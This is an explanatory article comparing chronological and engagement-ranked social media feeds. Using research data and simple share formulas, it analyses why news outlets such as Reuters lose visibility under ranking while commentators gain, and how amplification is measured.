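# Which accounts gain or lose visibility under engagement ranking: news outlets, frequent posters and spam

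## How a chronological feed and an engagement-ranked feed choose posts

Social media platforms arrange posts in two main ways. A chronological (or reverse-chronological) feed lists posts from the accounts the reader follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed first shows the posts that the platform's software predicts the reader will like, reply to, repost, watch or linger on. Some accounts are prominent in one and almost absent from the other. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recorded the top ten posts in both feeds for 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The news agency Reuters accounted for 532 of the chronological posts and 14 of the ranked ones.

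Many of the users took part more than once, so each set held roughly 17,000 posts. Reuters' feed share, the fraction of posts shown to readers that came from its account, was about 3 percent in one feed and under a tenth of one percent in the other. The researchers captured both feeds for each person at the same time, so the readers, the accounts they followed and the stories Reuters had published were the same, and only the method of selecting posts differed. Much of the gap may come from the ordinary working of the two methods rather than from a penalty on news.

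### Newest first

To build a chronological feed, a platform collects recent posts from the accounts a reader follows and sorts them from newest to oldest, without estimating what the reader would enjoy. Each post moves down as other followed accounts post something newer. In the Twitter data, the median post at the top of the feed was 92 minutes old in chronological feeds and about 15 hours old in ranked feeds.

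A chronological feed can include posts by accounts the reader doesn't follow. X's developer documentation describes its reverse-chronological timeline as the most recent posts, reposts and replies from the user and the accounts they follow, so if a friend reposts a stranger's post, it appears in the reader's feed. This is probably why Milli and colleagues found that readers followed the author of only 69 percent of the posts in their chronological feeds. Reposts would also help to explain why one in twenty of those posts was more than two days old, since a new repost can bring an old post back to the top.

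An account can gain visibility in a chronological feed without gaining followers if its followers repost it often. Some of Reuters' 532 posts may have appeared through such reposts.

### Ranked by predicted engagement

Platforms rank posts because ranking keeps people coming back. In company experiments, users with ranked feeds typically used the service on 1 to 9 percent more days over the long run than users with chronological feeds, according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), a note for the Integrity Institute, a professional group for people who work on platform safety. Ranking has four steps, and X is the easiest case to follow because it has published code for its ranked "For you" feed.

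The software first builds a shortlist of posts that might suit the reader. Twitter called this step "candidate sourcing", Fortune (2023) reported when the company first released code. The shortlist mixes in-network posts, from accounts the reader follows, with out-of-network posts, from other accounts. Out-of-network posts take up room, but they cannot explain why Reuters lost about 97 percent of its places. The share of posts from followed accounts fell only from 69 percent in the chronological feeds to 57 percent in the ranked ones.

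**Predicting engagement.** For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that the reader will respond in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model covered ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, describes a model that draws on the author, the author's network, the text, the first reactions to the post and thousands of other signals. As reactions come in, they outweigh the other signals. According to Cunningham, the best predictors are usually how often the reader has engaged with similar posts, such as those by the same author, and how often other people have engaged with the post.

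Engagement ranking can work against a wire service. Someone can read a Reuters headline in three seconds, learn what they wanted to know and scroll on. Because they didn't like the post, reply or spend close to two minutes on it, the model is likely to predict low engagement with the next Reuters headline.

**Combining the predictions.** The software then merges the estimates into one score. Cunningham describes the core of most platforms' ranking as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates. Up to a constant, this is a sum:

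$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Each $p$ is the predicted probability of one response, and each $w$ is the weight the platform gives that response. A response the platform wants to avoid, such as blocking the author, can carry a negative weight.

In this invented example, a like is worth 1, a reply 10 and a block −100. A news headline has a 2 percent chance of a like, a 0.1 percent chance of a reply and almost no chance of a block, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. A commentator's provocative post has a 4 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.02 percent chance of a block, so it scores 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.12. That is four times the headline's score, and the post could outrank the headline even if it were hours older. If a reply were worth only 1, the scores would be 0.021 and 0.03, and the commentator would lose most of that lead even though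 readers behaved the same way.

The choice of weights therefore affects which kinds of author do well, and platforms revise the weights. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. Cunningham reports that clicks fell at first while long-run retention rose.

Platforms then adjust the ranking with rules that have little to do with engagement. X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* says that the company filters out content that might be harmful, abusive or "spammy". Cunningham mentions hundreds of further tweaks, which raise or lower posts according to their format, the reader's relationship to the author or whether a classifier predicts that they are spam. Many platforms also have diversity rules to keep a feed from becoming too repetitive. An author-diversity rule lowers the score of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed. This would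 constantly affect an agency that publishes all morning, but would barely affect someone who posts once a day.

X no longer runs the system behind the Reuters numbers. The company published a new version in January 2026, and CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reported that an AI model now filters and ranks posts in place of hand-written rules. The model shares its architecture with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and learns from each user's past interactions. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced two more changes, meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies. The 2023 figures are therefore good evidence of what engagement ranking can do to a news account, but weaker evidence of what X does to one today.

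### Who gets which feed in 2026

X offers both kinds of feed, in tabs named "For you" and "Following". According to X's help pages, the app reopens on whichever tab the user last had open. Twitter adopted this arrangement in January 2023, after it briefly made "For you" the default and users complained (Fortune, 2023). The Following tab is no longer reliably chronological. By February 2026, according to the technology site Roboin (2026), X had split it into "Popular" and "Most recent" and set the default to "Popular", which leaves out some posts. Users have to switch to "Most recent" to see everything. Anyone who compares the two tabs without checking that setting may be comparing two ranked feeds.

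Instagram shows the ranked feed by default. In December 2026 its owner, Meta, began letting American teenagers choose a home feed of only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) traces the change to an $18 billion settlement with state attorneys general over harm to young users. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make the chronological feed the default. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) points out that adults cannot set that default for themselves. The chronological feed is still opt-in for teenagers, and EPIC, an American privacy group, criticised the settlement for this.

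Australia is consulting on a rule that would make platforms offer everyone a chronological option. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, opposes the idea. He said a chronological feed gets "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers", while creators get drowned out and friends even more so (quoted in Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). He has a commercial stake in the question. He also said that people spend much less time on a chronological Instagram, and estimated that engagement can drop by half (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Still, his description of who fills a chronological feed fits the Twitter data fairly well.

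### News outlets, other frequent posters and commentators

News organisations had the largest presence at the top of the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected. Reuters and the New York Times came first, and CNN, Fox News, the Associated Press and the Washington Post were also in the top ten.

The chronological feed also included posts from accounts that post a great deal but have nothing to do with journalism, such as deal alerts, sports leagues, game companies and other brands. FatKidDeals, which posts bargains, supplied more of the chronological posts than CNN did. If ranking reduced the visibility of news outlets but not of these accounts, the cause would probably be something about news. If it reduced both, how often accounts post would be a more likely cause.

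The ranked feeds showed more posts from individual commentators and influencers. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, led by a wide margin, followed by political commentators such as Ron Filipkowski and Jack Posobiec and by accounts that post memes and video clips. Posobiec was among the 25 most common authors in both feeds, so a commentator can also be a frequent poster.

### News accounts and news links

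"News" can mean the posts an outlet publishes from its own account, or posts by anyone that link to the outlet's articles. The visibility of one can change without the other. For example, suppose Reuters posts a headline with a link to the story, and later a video clip with no link. A reader shares the link with a comment, and a commentator posts a screenshot of the headline with an angry response. A count of posts by the Reuters account includes the headline and the clip, while a count of links to the Reuters website includes the headline and the reader's post. Neither includes the screenshot, which may well have the most readers of the four posts.

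The 532 and the 14 are counts by account. They show that Reuters' own posts almost vanished from the top of the ranked feed, but they don't measure how much Reuters reporting reached people through other accounts' posts.

### Three meanings of spam

Defenders of ranking often say that chronological feeds invite spam. People use "spam" to mean at least three things, and whether the claim is true depends on which one they mean.

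One kind of spam is flooding, or taking up feed space by posting very often. Readers chose to follow these accounts, and each post may be good. Milli and colleagues use "spam" in this sense. They suggest that news outlets lose visibility under engagement ranking because they post more often than ordinary accounts, and that the chronological feed is vulnerable to "this kind of spam" while the ranked feed is not. This usage would include Reuters, which most of its followers would not consider a spammer.

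Unsolicited or deceptive posts, such as scams, fake giveaways and posts from fake accounts, are closer to what "spam" means in email. The reader did not ask for them, and the sender usually hides who they are or what they want. A single post with a fraudulent link counts as spam in this sense.

The word "spam" also covers engagement bait, meaning posts written to provoke reactions, such as a plea to like and share or a headline that withholds the fact the reader wants. Cunningham lists both among the things Facebook has learned to demote because they draw clicks but leave people dissatisfied. Engagement bait gains most from a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions. In a feed sorted only by time, a plea for likes doesn't move a post higher.

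## What posting more often earns in each feed: the theory

Milli and colleagues suggested that news outlets lose visibility under engagement ranking because they post more often than ordinary accounts. This can't be the whole explanation, because posting more often gets an account more space in both chronological and ranked feeds. An outlet loses visibility under ranking only if each of its posts is less likely to be shown than the posts competing with it.

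### Share and position in a chronological feed

Suppose an account, $i$, posts $r_i$ times a day, and all the accounts a reader follows, including $i$, post $R$ times a day between them. If everyone posts at a steady rate and the reader opens the app at a random moment, each post on the screen comes from $i$ with probability $r_i/R$. That is the account's expected feed share:

$$\text{chronological share} = \frac{r_i}{R}$$

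A hypothetical reader follows one news outlet that posts 100 times a day and 50 friends who each post twice a day. The outlet writes 100 of the day's 200 posts, so it fills half the feed, while each friend fills 1 percent. If the reader unfollowed 25 friends, the outlet's share would rise to 67 percent without any change in its posting. The share would rise by the same amount if the reader kept all 50 friends and the outlet doubled its posts.

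Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues reach the same formula in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) by treating the feed as a queue, in which a post leaves the top ten once ten newer posts have arrived. At 200 posts a day, that takes 72 minutes on average, or a twentieth of a day. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. The outlet's 100 daily posts therefore fill an average of five of the ten places.

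The queue model also gives the chance that a reader finds at least one post by the account among the top $K$:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r_i}{R}\right)^K$$

For the top ten, that chance is 99.9 percent for the outlet and just under 10 percent for a friend. A friend who goes from two posts a day to four nearly doubles that chance, to 18 percent. The outlet can gain almost nothing on this measure, because its extra posts go to a reader who has already seen one.

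In *REDQUEEN*, Zarezade, Upadhyay and colleagues (2016) looked instead at how far down a follower's feed an account's latest post sits, counting the posts by other people that have arrived since. The count grows by one with each of those posts and returns to zero when the account posts again. If everyone posts at random times and at a steady rate, the average count is the others' posting rate divided by the account's own. On average, the outlet's latest post has one newer post above it, and a friend's has 99.

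Posts near the top of a feed tend to get more attention and engagement than those below. In an experiment reported in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), the top-ranked post drew a disproportionate share of both, whatever its content. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers on Bluesky, a social network where people can choose among many feeds. How often users liked or reposted a post in that feed also depended strongly on how high it appeared.

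Zarezade and colleagues then worked out how often an account should post if it wants to stay near the top without posting too much. The best rate at any moment is proportional to the position of its latest post, so it is zero right after the account posts and rises with each newer post from someone else. They tested the rule on the 2009 tweets of 2,000 Twitter users, whose followers' timelines they reconstructed newest first. With roughly the same number of posts as the users had made, the rule kept an account's latest post at the top about 3.5 times as long on average. Timing therefore matters as well as volume, since ten posts in one minute mostly push each other down, but $r_i/R$ leaves timing out.

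### Feed share when posts must clear a bar

Now suppose the platform scores every post and the reader sees only those above some bar. If a post by $i$ clears the bar with probability $p_i$, the account gets $r_i p_i$ posts through each day, and its share is

$$\text{ranked share} = \frac{r_i\,p_i}{\sum_j r_j\,p_j}$$

The sum runs over all the accounts the reader follows. Hargreaves and colleagues get the same expression when a filter removes some posts before the rest enter the queue.

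Dividing the ranked share by the chronological share shows how much an account gains or loses from ranking:

$$\frac{\text{ranked share}}{\text{chronological share}} = \frac{p_i}{\bar p}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{\sum_j r_j\,p_j}{R}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average chance across all the posts available to the reader, so accounts that post more count for more in it. An account's own posting rate matters only through its effect on that average. Two accounts with the same $p$ lose the same proportion of their feed share, even if one posts 100 times a day and the other twice.

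Suppose each outlet post in the example has a 1 percent chance of clearing the bar and each friend's post has an 8 percent chance. On an average day, one outlet post and eight posts from friends clear it, so the outlet's share falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. Each friend's share rises from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent.

Reuters had 532 posts in the chronological feeds and 14 in the ranked ones, a ratio of about 0.026. On this simple model, a Reuters post was about one-fortieth as likely as the average post to reach the top ten, or about one-thirtieth as likely leaving out posts from accounts the readers didn't follow. The figure combines the effects of everything that kept Reuters out, including low predicted engagement and any rule against repeating an author.

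Hargreaves and colleagues also provide evidence on how $p$ varies. In the weeks before the Italian election of March 2018, they ran six test accounts on Facebook that followed the same 30 pages. Five accounts each "liked" the pages of one political camp, and the sixth liked none. Even in the sixth account's feed, pages did not appear in proportion to how often they posted. *Il Giornale*, a newspaper that posted more than any other page, got little space except in the right-leaning account's feed. *La Repubblica*, another newspaper, got a fairly large share in every account's feed, so Facebook was evidently not treating all newspapers alike.

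The queue formula reproduced the shares at the top of the feed with an $R^2$ of 0.98 when the researchers used the rate at which each page's posts had actually reached each test account. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because those rates already included the effect of Facebook's filtering. When the model used only the list of pages an account liked, the $R^2$ at the top was 0.13. The formula is therefore sound for calculating shares from known rates, but it doesn't explain why one post reaches an account and another does not.

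### Doubling output, with and without a limit on authors

If the outlet doubles its output to 200 posts a day and nothing else changes, its chronological share rises from 50 to 67 percent and its ranked share from 11 to 20 percent. The proportional gain is larger under ranking, where the outlet's share grows by 80 percent, compared with a third in the chronological feed. The absolute gain is smaller, at about one extra place in the top ten compared with nearly two.

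An author-diversity rule changes this, in the simplest case by letting each author appear only once per visit. Suppose the reader opens the app once a day and looks through everything that has cleared the bar. The chance that at least one of the outlet's 100 posts clears it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. For a friend with two posts it is $1 - 0.92^2$, about 15 percent, so the 50 friends together supply about 7.7 posts. The outlet's share is 0.63 out of 8.3, or 8 percent. Doubling its output raises that only to 10 percent, and its share cannot exceed 11.5 percent however much it posts.

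Real platforms tend to use softer rules, roughly equivalent to always keeping an author's first qualifying post, keeping the second with probability one half, the third with one quarter, and so on.

| Feed | Outlet's share at 100 posts a day | At 200 posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 50% | 67% |
| Ranked, no author rule | 11% | 20% |
| Ranked, each repeat half as likely to stay | 9% | 14% |
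| Ranked, one post per author | 8% | 10% |

Most of the outlet's loss at 100 posts a day comes from each post's low chance of being shown. The author rule has a larger effect on what the outlet could gain by doubling its posts. In a chronological feed, the same limit of one post per author would cut the outlet's share from 50 to 10 percent for a reader who looked at ten posts, because nearly always exactly one of them would be the outlet's. A reader who went through the whole day's posts would find the outlet once among 51 authors.

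The effect also depends on how often the reader visits. If the reader opens the app ten times a day and the limit resets each time, the outlet rarely has two qualifying posts in the same visit, so the rule barely reduces its visibility.

Hargreaves and colleagues analyse a more extreme design in which every page gets the same average space. If one page posts fifty times as often as another, its posts stay in the feed for one-fiftieth as long. A page that doubles its output halves the time each post stays up and gains no extra space. They point out that this penalises prolific publishers more heavily than removing the same fraction of every page's posts.

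### When the chance per post changes

These results treat $p$ as a fixed property of an account, but it could easily fall as the account posts more. An outlet that already covers the day's main stories would have to fill another 100 posts with lesser ones. Space is also limited, so if more posts qualify, the platform has to raise the threshold for showing them, which may hurt the weakest posts most. Posting more helps an account only if $r_i p_i$ grows. If doubling output cut the outlet's chance per post from 1 to 0.5 percent, its ranked share would stay at 11 percent.

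An account's past can also affect $p$. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares how identical texts by different authors fared in Bluesky's custom feeds. In a third of the matched sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. The difference was associated with the author's history on that feed. In 6,768 comparisons between an author the feed had returned before and one it had not, the newcomer's copy ranked better only 16 percent of the time. Newcomers still ranked lower in 74 percent of the comparisons where they had more followers.

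This is a correlation, and custom feeds on Bluesky may work differently from the main feed on X or Instagram. If the pattern holds more widely, though, posting often could bring a delayed benefit, since an account that has appeared in a feed once would find it easier to appear again than one that never has.

### Simulated feeds with many authors

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) estimated how strongly posting rate affected visibility on Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. Their model, released in October 2026, covers prominent news outlets and politicians, whom they call leaders, and the users who retweeted them. After they filtered for steady activity, each month's data had 75 to 90 leaders and about 7,400 to 9,400 users.

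The model first estimates which leaders' posts a user sees, then whether the user retweets them. The chance that a given post on the user's screen comes from leader $l$ is proportional to

$$A_l^{\gamma}\,\omega_{ul}$$

where $A_l$ is the number of posts the leader published that month and $\omega_{ul}$ is the recommender's preference for showing leader $l$ to user $u$. The researchers estimate the preference from the retweets of similar users. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much posting rate counts. At 1, exposure rises in proportion to the number of posts, as in the share formulas above. At 0, posting more makes no difference.

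The fitted value of $\gamma$ was below 1 throughout the period, so posting more increased visibility, but less than proportionally. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, doubling output would multiply the outlet's weight by 1.4 and raise its share in the example from 11 to 15 percent, compared with 20 percent under the simple formula. The evidence for $\gamma$ is indirect because the researchers could see retweets but not views.

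To simulate a chronological feed, they set $\gamma$ to 1 and removed the recommender's preferences. Each user then saw only leaders they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much each one posted. Each leader's share of the feed was again $r_i/R$, with retweets used in place of follows.

When every user got this feed, retweets fell by 1.5 per user a month on average, although they rose in about a third of the simulations. In every simulation, each user's retweets became more evenly spread across leaders. The change was equivalent to each user spreading their attention across about one more leader, or 1.2 percent of the leaders in the data. The leaders' audiences also overlapped more.

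Filling the feed in proportion to posting rate spread attention more evenly, even though it gave frequent posters more space. The fitted recommender had been steering users towards the leaders whom similar users favoured, and removing that influence evidently had the larger effect. The researchers measured how users divided their retweets but did not report individual outlets' share of the feed, so a newspaper could take up more of the feed while users retweeted a wider range of leaders.

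They also tried halving both $\gamma$ and the weight on similar users. Retweets rose by 3.8 per user, which they attribute to the lower $\gamma$ shifting exposure from the most active leaders to those with whom users had stronger ties. This fits the worked example's assumption that frequent posters have a lower chance per post, since users presumably retweeted a smaller fraction of what the busiest leaders published.

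Two other recent simulations measure how evenly a feed spreads attention among authors, with opposite results. Both use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when a few get nearly everything. Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, simulated feeds on a network of 1,005 people based on European email records, with posting rates that followed survey data. Views had a Gini of 0.91 in the newest-first feed and 0.58 in a feed ranked by each reader's interests. On two of their three artificial networks, the two feeds had the same Gini.

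Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated 500 users with personas run by a language model. Half of each user's ten-post timeline came from accounts the user didn't follow, and for that half the basic version favoured posts with many reposts. Showing the newest of these posts first instead lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts.

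The type of ranking probably explains much of the disagreement. Ranking by popularity sends everyone to the same few authors, while ranking by each reader's interests can send different readers to different authors. Neither simulation tests flooding, because Lee and Sundaram allowed each author only one live post at a time, and Larooij and Törnberg chose at random which user would act next, so no account posted far more than the others.

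### The incentive to flood

One more post a day raises an account's feed share $s$ by roughly $s(1-s)/r$. In the chronological example, an extra post adds 0.25 percentage points to the outlet's share and 0.50 to a friend's. Ranking lowers the outlet's gain to 0.10 points and raises the friend's to 0.87. Adding the one-post limit lowers the outlet's gain further, to 0.04 points. Ranking thus weakens the incentive to post more often for accounts whose posts do badly and strengthens it for those whose posts do well.

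Whether an extra post is worth making depends on its cost. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which creators choose how often to post. Each creator gets a share of every reader's attention, calculated much like the ranked share above, and bears a cost that rises with output. The game has a single equilibrium, at which no creator can do better by changing only their own posting rate. In the paper's analysis and simulations, creators produced less in total when posts were matched more precisely to readers, and more when readers were shown a more random mix.

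A newspaper that automatically posts every headline can add one more with almost no effort, so even 0.04 points may be worth having. Accounts also compete with one another. If all 51 accounts in the example doubled their output, every account's share would stay the same, and a reader of the chronological feed would have 200 more posts a day to get through. Zarezade and colleagues assumed that only one account used their posting rule and left competition to future work. If two accounts in the same feed used it, each would respond to the other's posts by posting more.

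Extra exposure can lead accounts to post more. Yao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, cite a study of a leading video platform in which creators who received extra exposure made many more videos without a drop in quality. They report a similar pattern on Instagram. An outlet that loses visibility under ranking might therefore post less, rather than post more to make up for the loss.

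Ranking also lets an outlet gain share without posting more, because doubling $p$ in the ranked formula has the same effect as doubling $r$. The outlet could reach 20 percent with 200 posts as weak as its current ones, or with 100 posts that each had a 2 percent chance. It might raise $p$ with better reporting or with more provocative headlines. A chronological feed does not directly reward a higher $p$.

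*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models creators who each make one item and choose only how much effort to put into its quality. The platform's most profitable policy gives the least able creators no attention and those just above a cut-off a substantial amount, so creators who might clear the cut-off have a strong reason to improve their work. The model does not cover what they would do if they could make many items instead of improving one.

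Readers can limit flooding by unfollowing, and this probably works better in a chronological feed. Suppose the outlet wants as much total space as possible across all its followers' feeds. Doubling its output raises its chronological share from 50 to 67 percent, so it loses total space if more than a quarter of its followers leave. Under ranking without an author rule, it loses total space only if more than 44 percent leave. Chronological readers would also be more annoyed, because six or seven of their top ten posts would come from the outlet, compared with two for ranked readers. Zarezade and colleagues and Pisani and colleagues all kept followers fixed, so their models cannot be used to estimate how many people would leave.

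## How an account's gain or loss is measured

Account-level amplification compares how much readers see of an account in a ranked feed with how much they see of it in a chronological feed. Researchers can count the account's posts, the fraction of the feed they fill or the number of people they reach, and an account can gain on one measure while losing on another. Researchers can compare these measures using the per-account counts that Milli and colleagues published for their 1,730 pairs of top-ten feeds.

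### Differences and ratios

Let $c$ be the number of an account's posts in the chronological feeds and $e$ the number in the ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues define an account's amplification as the difference, $e - c$. The ratio, $e/c$, gives the proportion instead, so 1 means no change and 0.25 means that the account kept a quarter of its places. The change in feed share is

$$\frac{e}{E} - \frac{c}{C}$$

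where $E$ and $C$ are the total numbers of posts collected from the ranked and chronological feeds. Both totals are about 17,300 here, so the change in share is just the difference divided by 17,300.

| Account | Chronological | Ranked | Difference | Ratio | Change in feed share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 532 | 14 | −518 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| New York Times | 529 | 135 | −394 | 0.26 | −2.3 |
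| CNN | 365 | 119 | −246 | 0.33 | −1.4 |
| Wario64 (deals) | 365 | 93 | −272 | 0.25 | −1.6 |
| POTUS (US president) | 206 | 295 | +89 | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 | +1,236 | 9.2 | +7.1 |
| vidsthatgohard | 6 | 103 | +97 | 17 | +0.6 |

Measured by the difference, the New York Times lost much more than Wario64, but only because it started with more places. The ratio is the same for both, since each kept 25.5 percent of its places. The ratio varied widely among news outlets, with CNN keeping a third of its places and Reuters under 3 percent.

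An account cannot lose more posts than it had, so ranking accounts by the difference in post counts leaves out small accounts that lost visibility. The Hill, a political news outlet, is last among the 25 biggest losers that Milli and colleagues list, with a loss of 63 posts. An account with 50 posts in the chronological feeds and none in the ranked feeds would not make that list. Large accounts also have an advantage among the winners. Jack Posobiec is on the winners' list after rising from 123 posts to 171, a 39 percent increase, while an account that went from 2 posts to 45 would have missed it.

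The ratio treats large and small accounts alike, but it is unreliable when the counts are low. The video account vidsthatgohard has a much higher ratio than Musk, but that ratio is based on only six chronological posts. If every post were an independent random draw, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm would be about $\sqrt{1/c + 1/e}$, giving a 95 percent range of roughly 8 to 11 for Musk and 7.5 to 39 for vidsthatgohard. The data therefore don't show which account gained more in proportion.

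The true ranges are wider, because one person's feed can hold several posts by the same account and some people took part repeatedly. The 169 users who took part four times supplied 39 percent of the recordings. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, avoids the problem of repeated participation by averaging the results for each test account before averaging across accounts, so each account counts equally however many days it was active.

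A ratio is also undefined when an account has no chronological posts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, handled this by adding 1 to both sides:

$$\left(\frac{\bar E_{\text{left}} + 1}{\bar E_{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Each $\bar E$ is the average number of times an account appeared per 1,000 posts in the timelines of a set of test accounts on X. The baseline here was a set of politically balanced test accounts, not a chronological feed. Applying the same adjustment to the table would cut vidsthatgohard's ratio from 17 to 5.2, but Musk's only from 9.2 to 8.3. The adjustment reduces noise, but it would also shrink a small account's real gain.

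### Posts shown and people reached

Breadth, the number of different readers who see at least one post, can rise while the post count falls, or fall while it rises. An account whose ten posts each go to a different reader has ten times the breadth of one whose ten posts all go to the same reader. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, measured breadth with Milli and colleagues' data. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

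In this balanced group, Musk's account reached 94 people in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones. The president's account reached 74 and 68, respectively, although its post count in the full sample rose from 206 to 295. Ranking may have shown the president's posts to slightly fewer people, but more often to each.

The difference in feed length is at least as likely an explanation. Efstratiou and colleagues used far more than the first ten posts, and their data held fewer posts from the ranked feeds. The average participant's chronological feeds contained about 85 different accounts, and the ranked ones 47. If the president's breadth had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have fallen from 74 readers to 41, so the actual figure of 68 looks more like a gain. CNN's fall from 46 readers to 23 is close to what the shorter feeds alone would produce, but the Associated Press's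 fall from 52 to 12 is too steep to explain that way. This correction is crude, since breadth doesn't shrink in exact proportion to the length of a feed, but it is enough to make the president's small loss weak evidence of anything.

Efstratiou and colleagues preferred to measure how many people see an account, because a few people can distort a count of the posts shown. Someone who follows only a handful of accounts will see each of them repeatedly in a chronological feed. The choice affected their results, since accounts without a clear political leaning reached more readers under ranking but their posts appeared less often.

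### Posts shown and posts published

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, did not record a chronological feed at all. They used a browser extension to log what Twitter displayed to 463 volunteers and compared it with everything that the accounts those people followed had published. For an account or a set of accounts $G$, the measure is

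$$a(G) = \left(\frac{\text{shown}_G / \text{published}_G}{\text{shown}_{\text{all}} / \text{published}_{\text{all}}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

This is the ratio $p_i/\bar p$ from the theory of feed shares, expressed as a percentage change. It compares the chance that a post by $G$ appeared with the chance for the average post by a followed account. The change was −22 percent for accounts that averaged more than ten posts a day, with a 95 percent interval from −25 to −18. It was +162 percent for accounts that averaged fewer than 1.4 posts a week, but the same noise problem widened the interval to about 45 to 319.

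The measure covers only followed accounts. More than a third of the posts the volunteers saw came from accounts they didn't follow, and Bouchaud and colleagues could find no neutral baseline for those.

### Groups of accounts

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, measured amplification for politicians and whole parties. They could do so because Twitter had kept a random 1 percent of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they compared these users with a random 4 percent who had the ranked one. For a set of posts on a given day, amplification is

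$$a = \left(\frac{R_{\text{ranked}} + 1}{4R_{\text{chron}} + 4} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Each $R$ is the number of people in a group who saw at least one of the posts. A post counts as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The 4 corrects for the sizes of the two groups. A result of 0 percent means that people in both groups were equally likely to see the posts, and 100 percent means that people with the ranked feed were twice as likely. Each person counts once a day, so the result reflects how many people saw the posts, not how many of the politician's posts each person saw.

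The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero, but they also lower the measured result for small accounts. Suppose one person in the chronological group and four in the ranked group see a politician's posts. These are equal shares of the two groups, yet the formula gives $5/8 - 1$, or −37.5 percent. With 1,000 and 4,000 people, the error is under a tenth of a percent. The formula is therefore reliable for a party but can mislead for a backbencher with a handful of readers a day.

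A party's amplification can also differ from the average of its members'. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people in chronological feeds, with no overlap between their audiences. Among an equal number of users with ranked feeds, each reaches 150 people, but they are the same 150. Each politician has gained 50 percent, while the party's reach has fallen from 200 people to 150, a loss of 25 percent.

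Huszár and colleagues found that group and individual measures can disagree. In Canada, the Conservatives as a group had an amplification of 167 percent and the Liberals 43 percent, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between an individual politician's amplification and party. They note that both results can be right because politicians' audiences overlap. They also warn that a few very active members can dominate a group's figure, so they recalculated it many times with randomly resampled members.

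For news, the researchers measured all posts that linked to an outlet's articles, whoever wrote them, because the outlets' own accounts supplied only a small fraction of views. On this measure, articles from outlets rated as left-wing by AllSides, a company that classifies media bias, had an amplification of 12 percent. The New York Times account could lose three-quarters of its places in the ranked feeds while links to newspapers gained readers.

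### Views per follower

On most platforms outsiders have no second feed to compare. They can still divide an account's views by its number of followers, either over a whole day or per post:

$$\frac{V}{F} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{V}{nF}$$

$V$ is the day's total views, $F$ the number of followers and $n$ the number of posts. The choice between counting views per follower over the day and per post matters a great deal for frequent posters. For example, an outlet with a million followers might publish 100 posts a day, each viewed 10,000 times, while a commentator with 100,000 followers publishes two, each viewed 20,000 times. Over the day, the outlet gets 1 view per follower and the commentator gets 0.4. Per post, the outlet gets 0.01 views per follower and the commentator gets 0.2, twenty times as many.

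Neither version isolates the effect of ranking. Many followers may have stopped using the platform, and some of the views come from people who don't follow the account. Researchers sometimes substitute engagement for views, since likes and shares are easier to collect. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites work by Edelson and colleagues, who found that misinformation sources on Facebook drew disproportionate engagement per follower. Those sources' readers may have been more inclined to respond, regardless of what Facebook showed them. Views per follower works best for tracking one account over time, though a fall could still mean that its followers are spending less time on the platform.

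### What a comparison with the chronological feed hides

A chronological top ten depends on when it is recorded. Its posts are typically less than two hours old, so a recording at ten in the morning mostly captures accounts that posted between eight and ten. If most of Milli and colleagues' participants took part during the American working day, the chronological counts would favour accounts that post at those hours. Bouchaud and colleagues avoided this by pooling two weeks of posts. The model by Pisani and colleagues uses monthly totals, so the order of posts has no effect.

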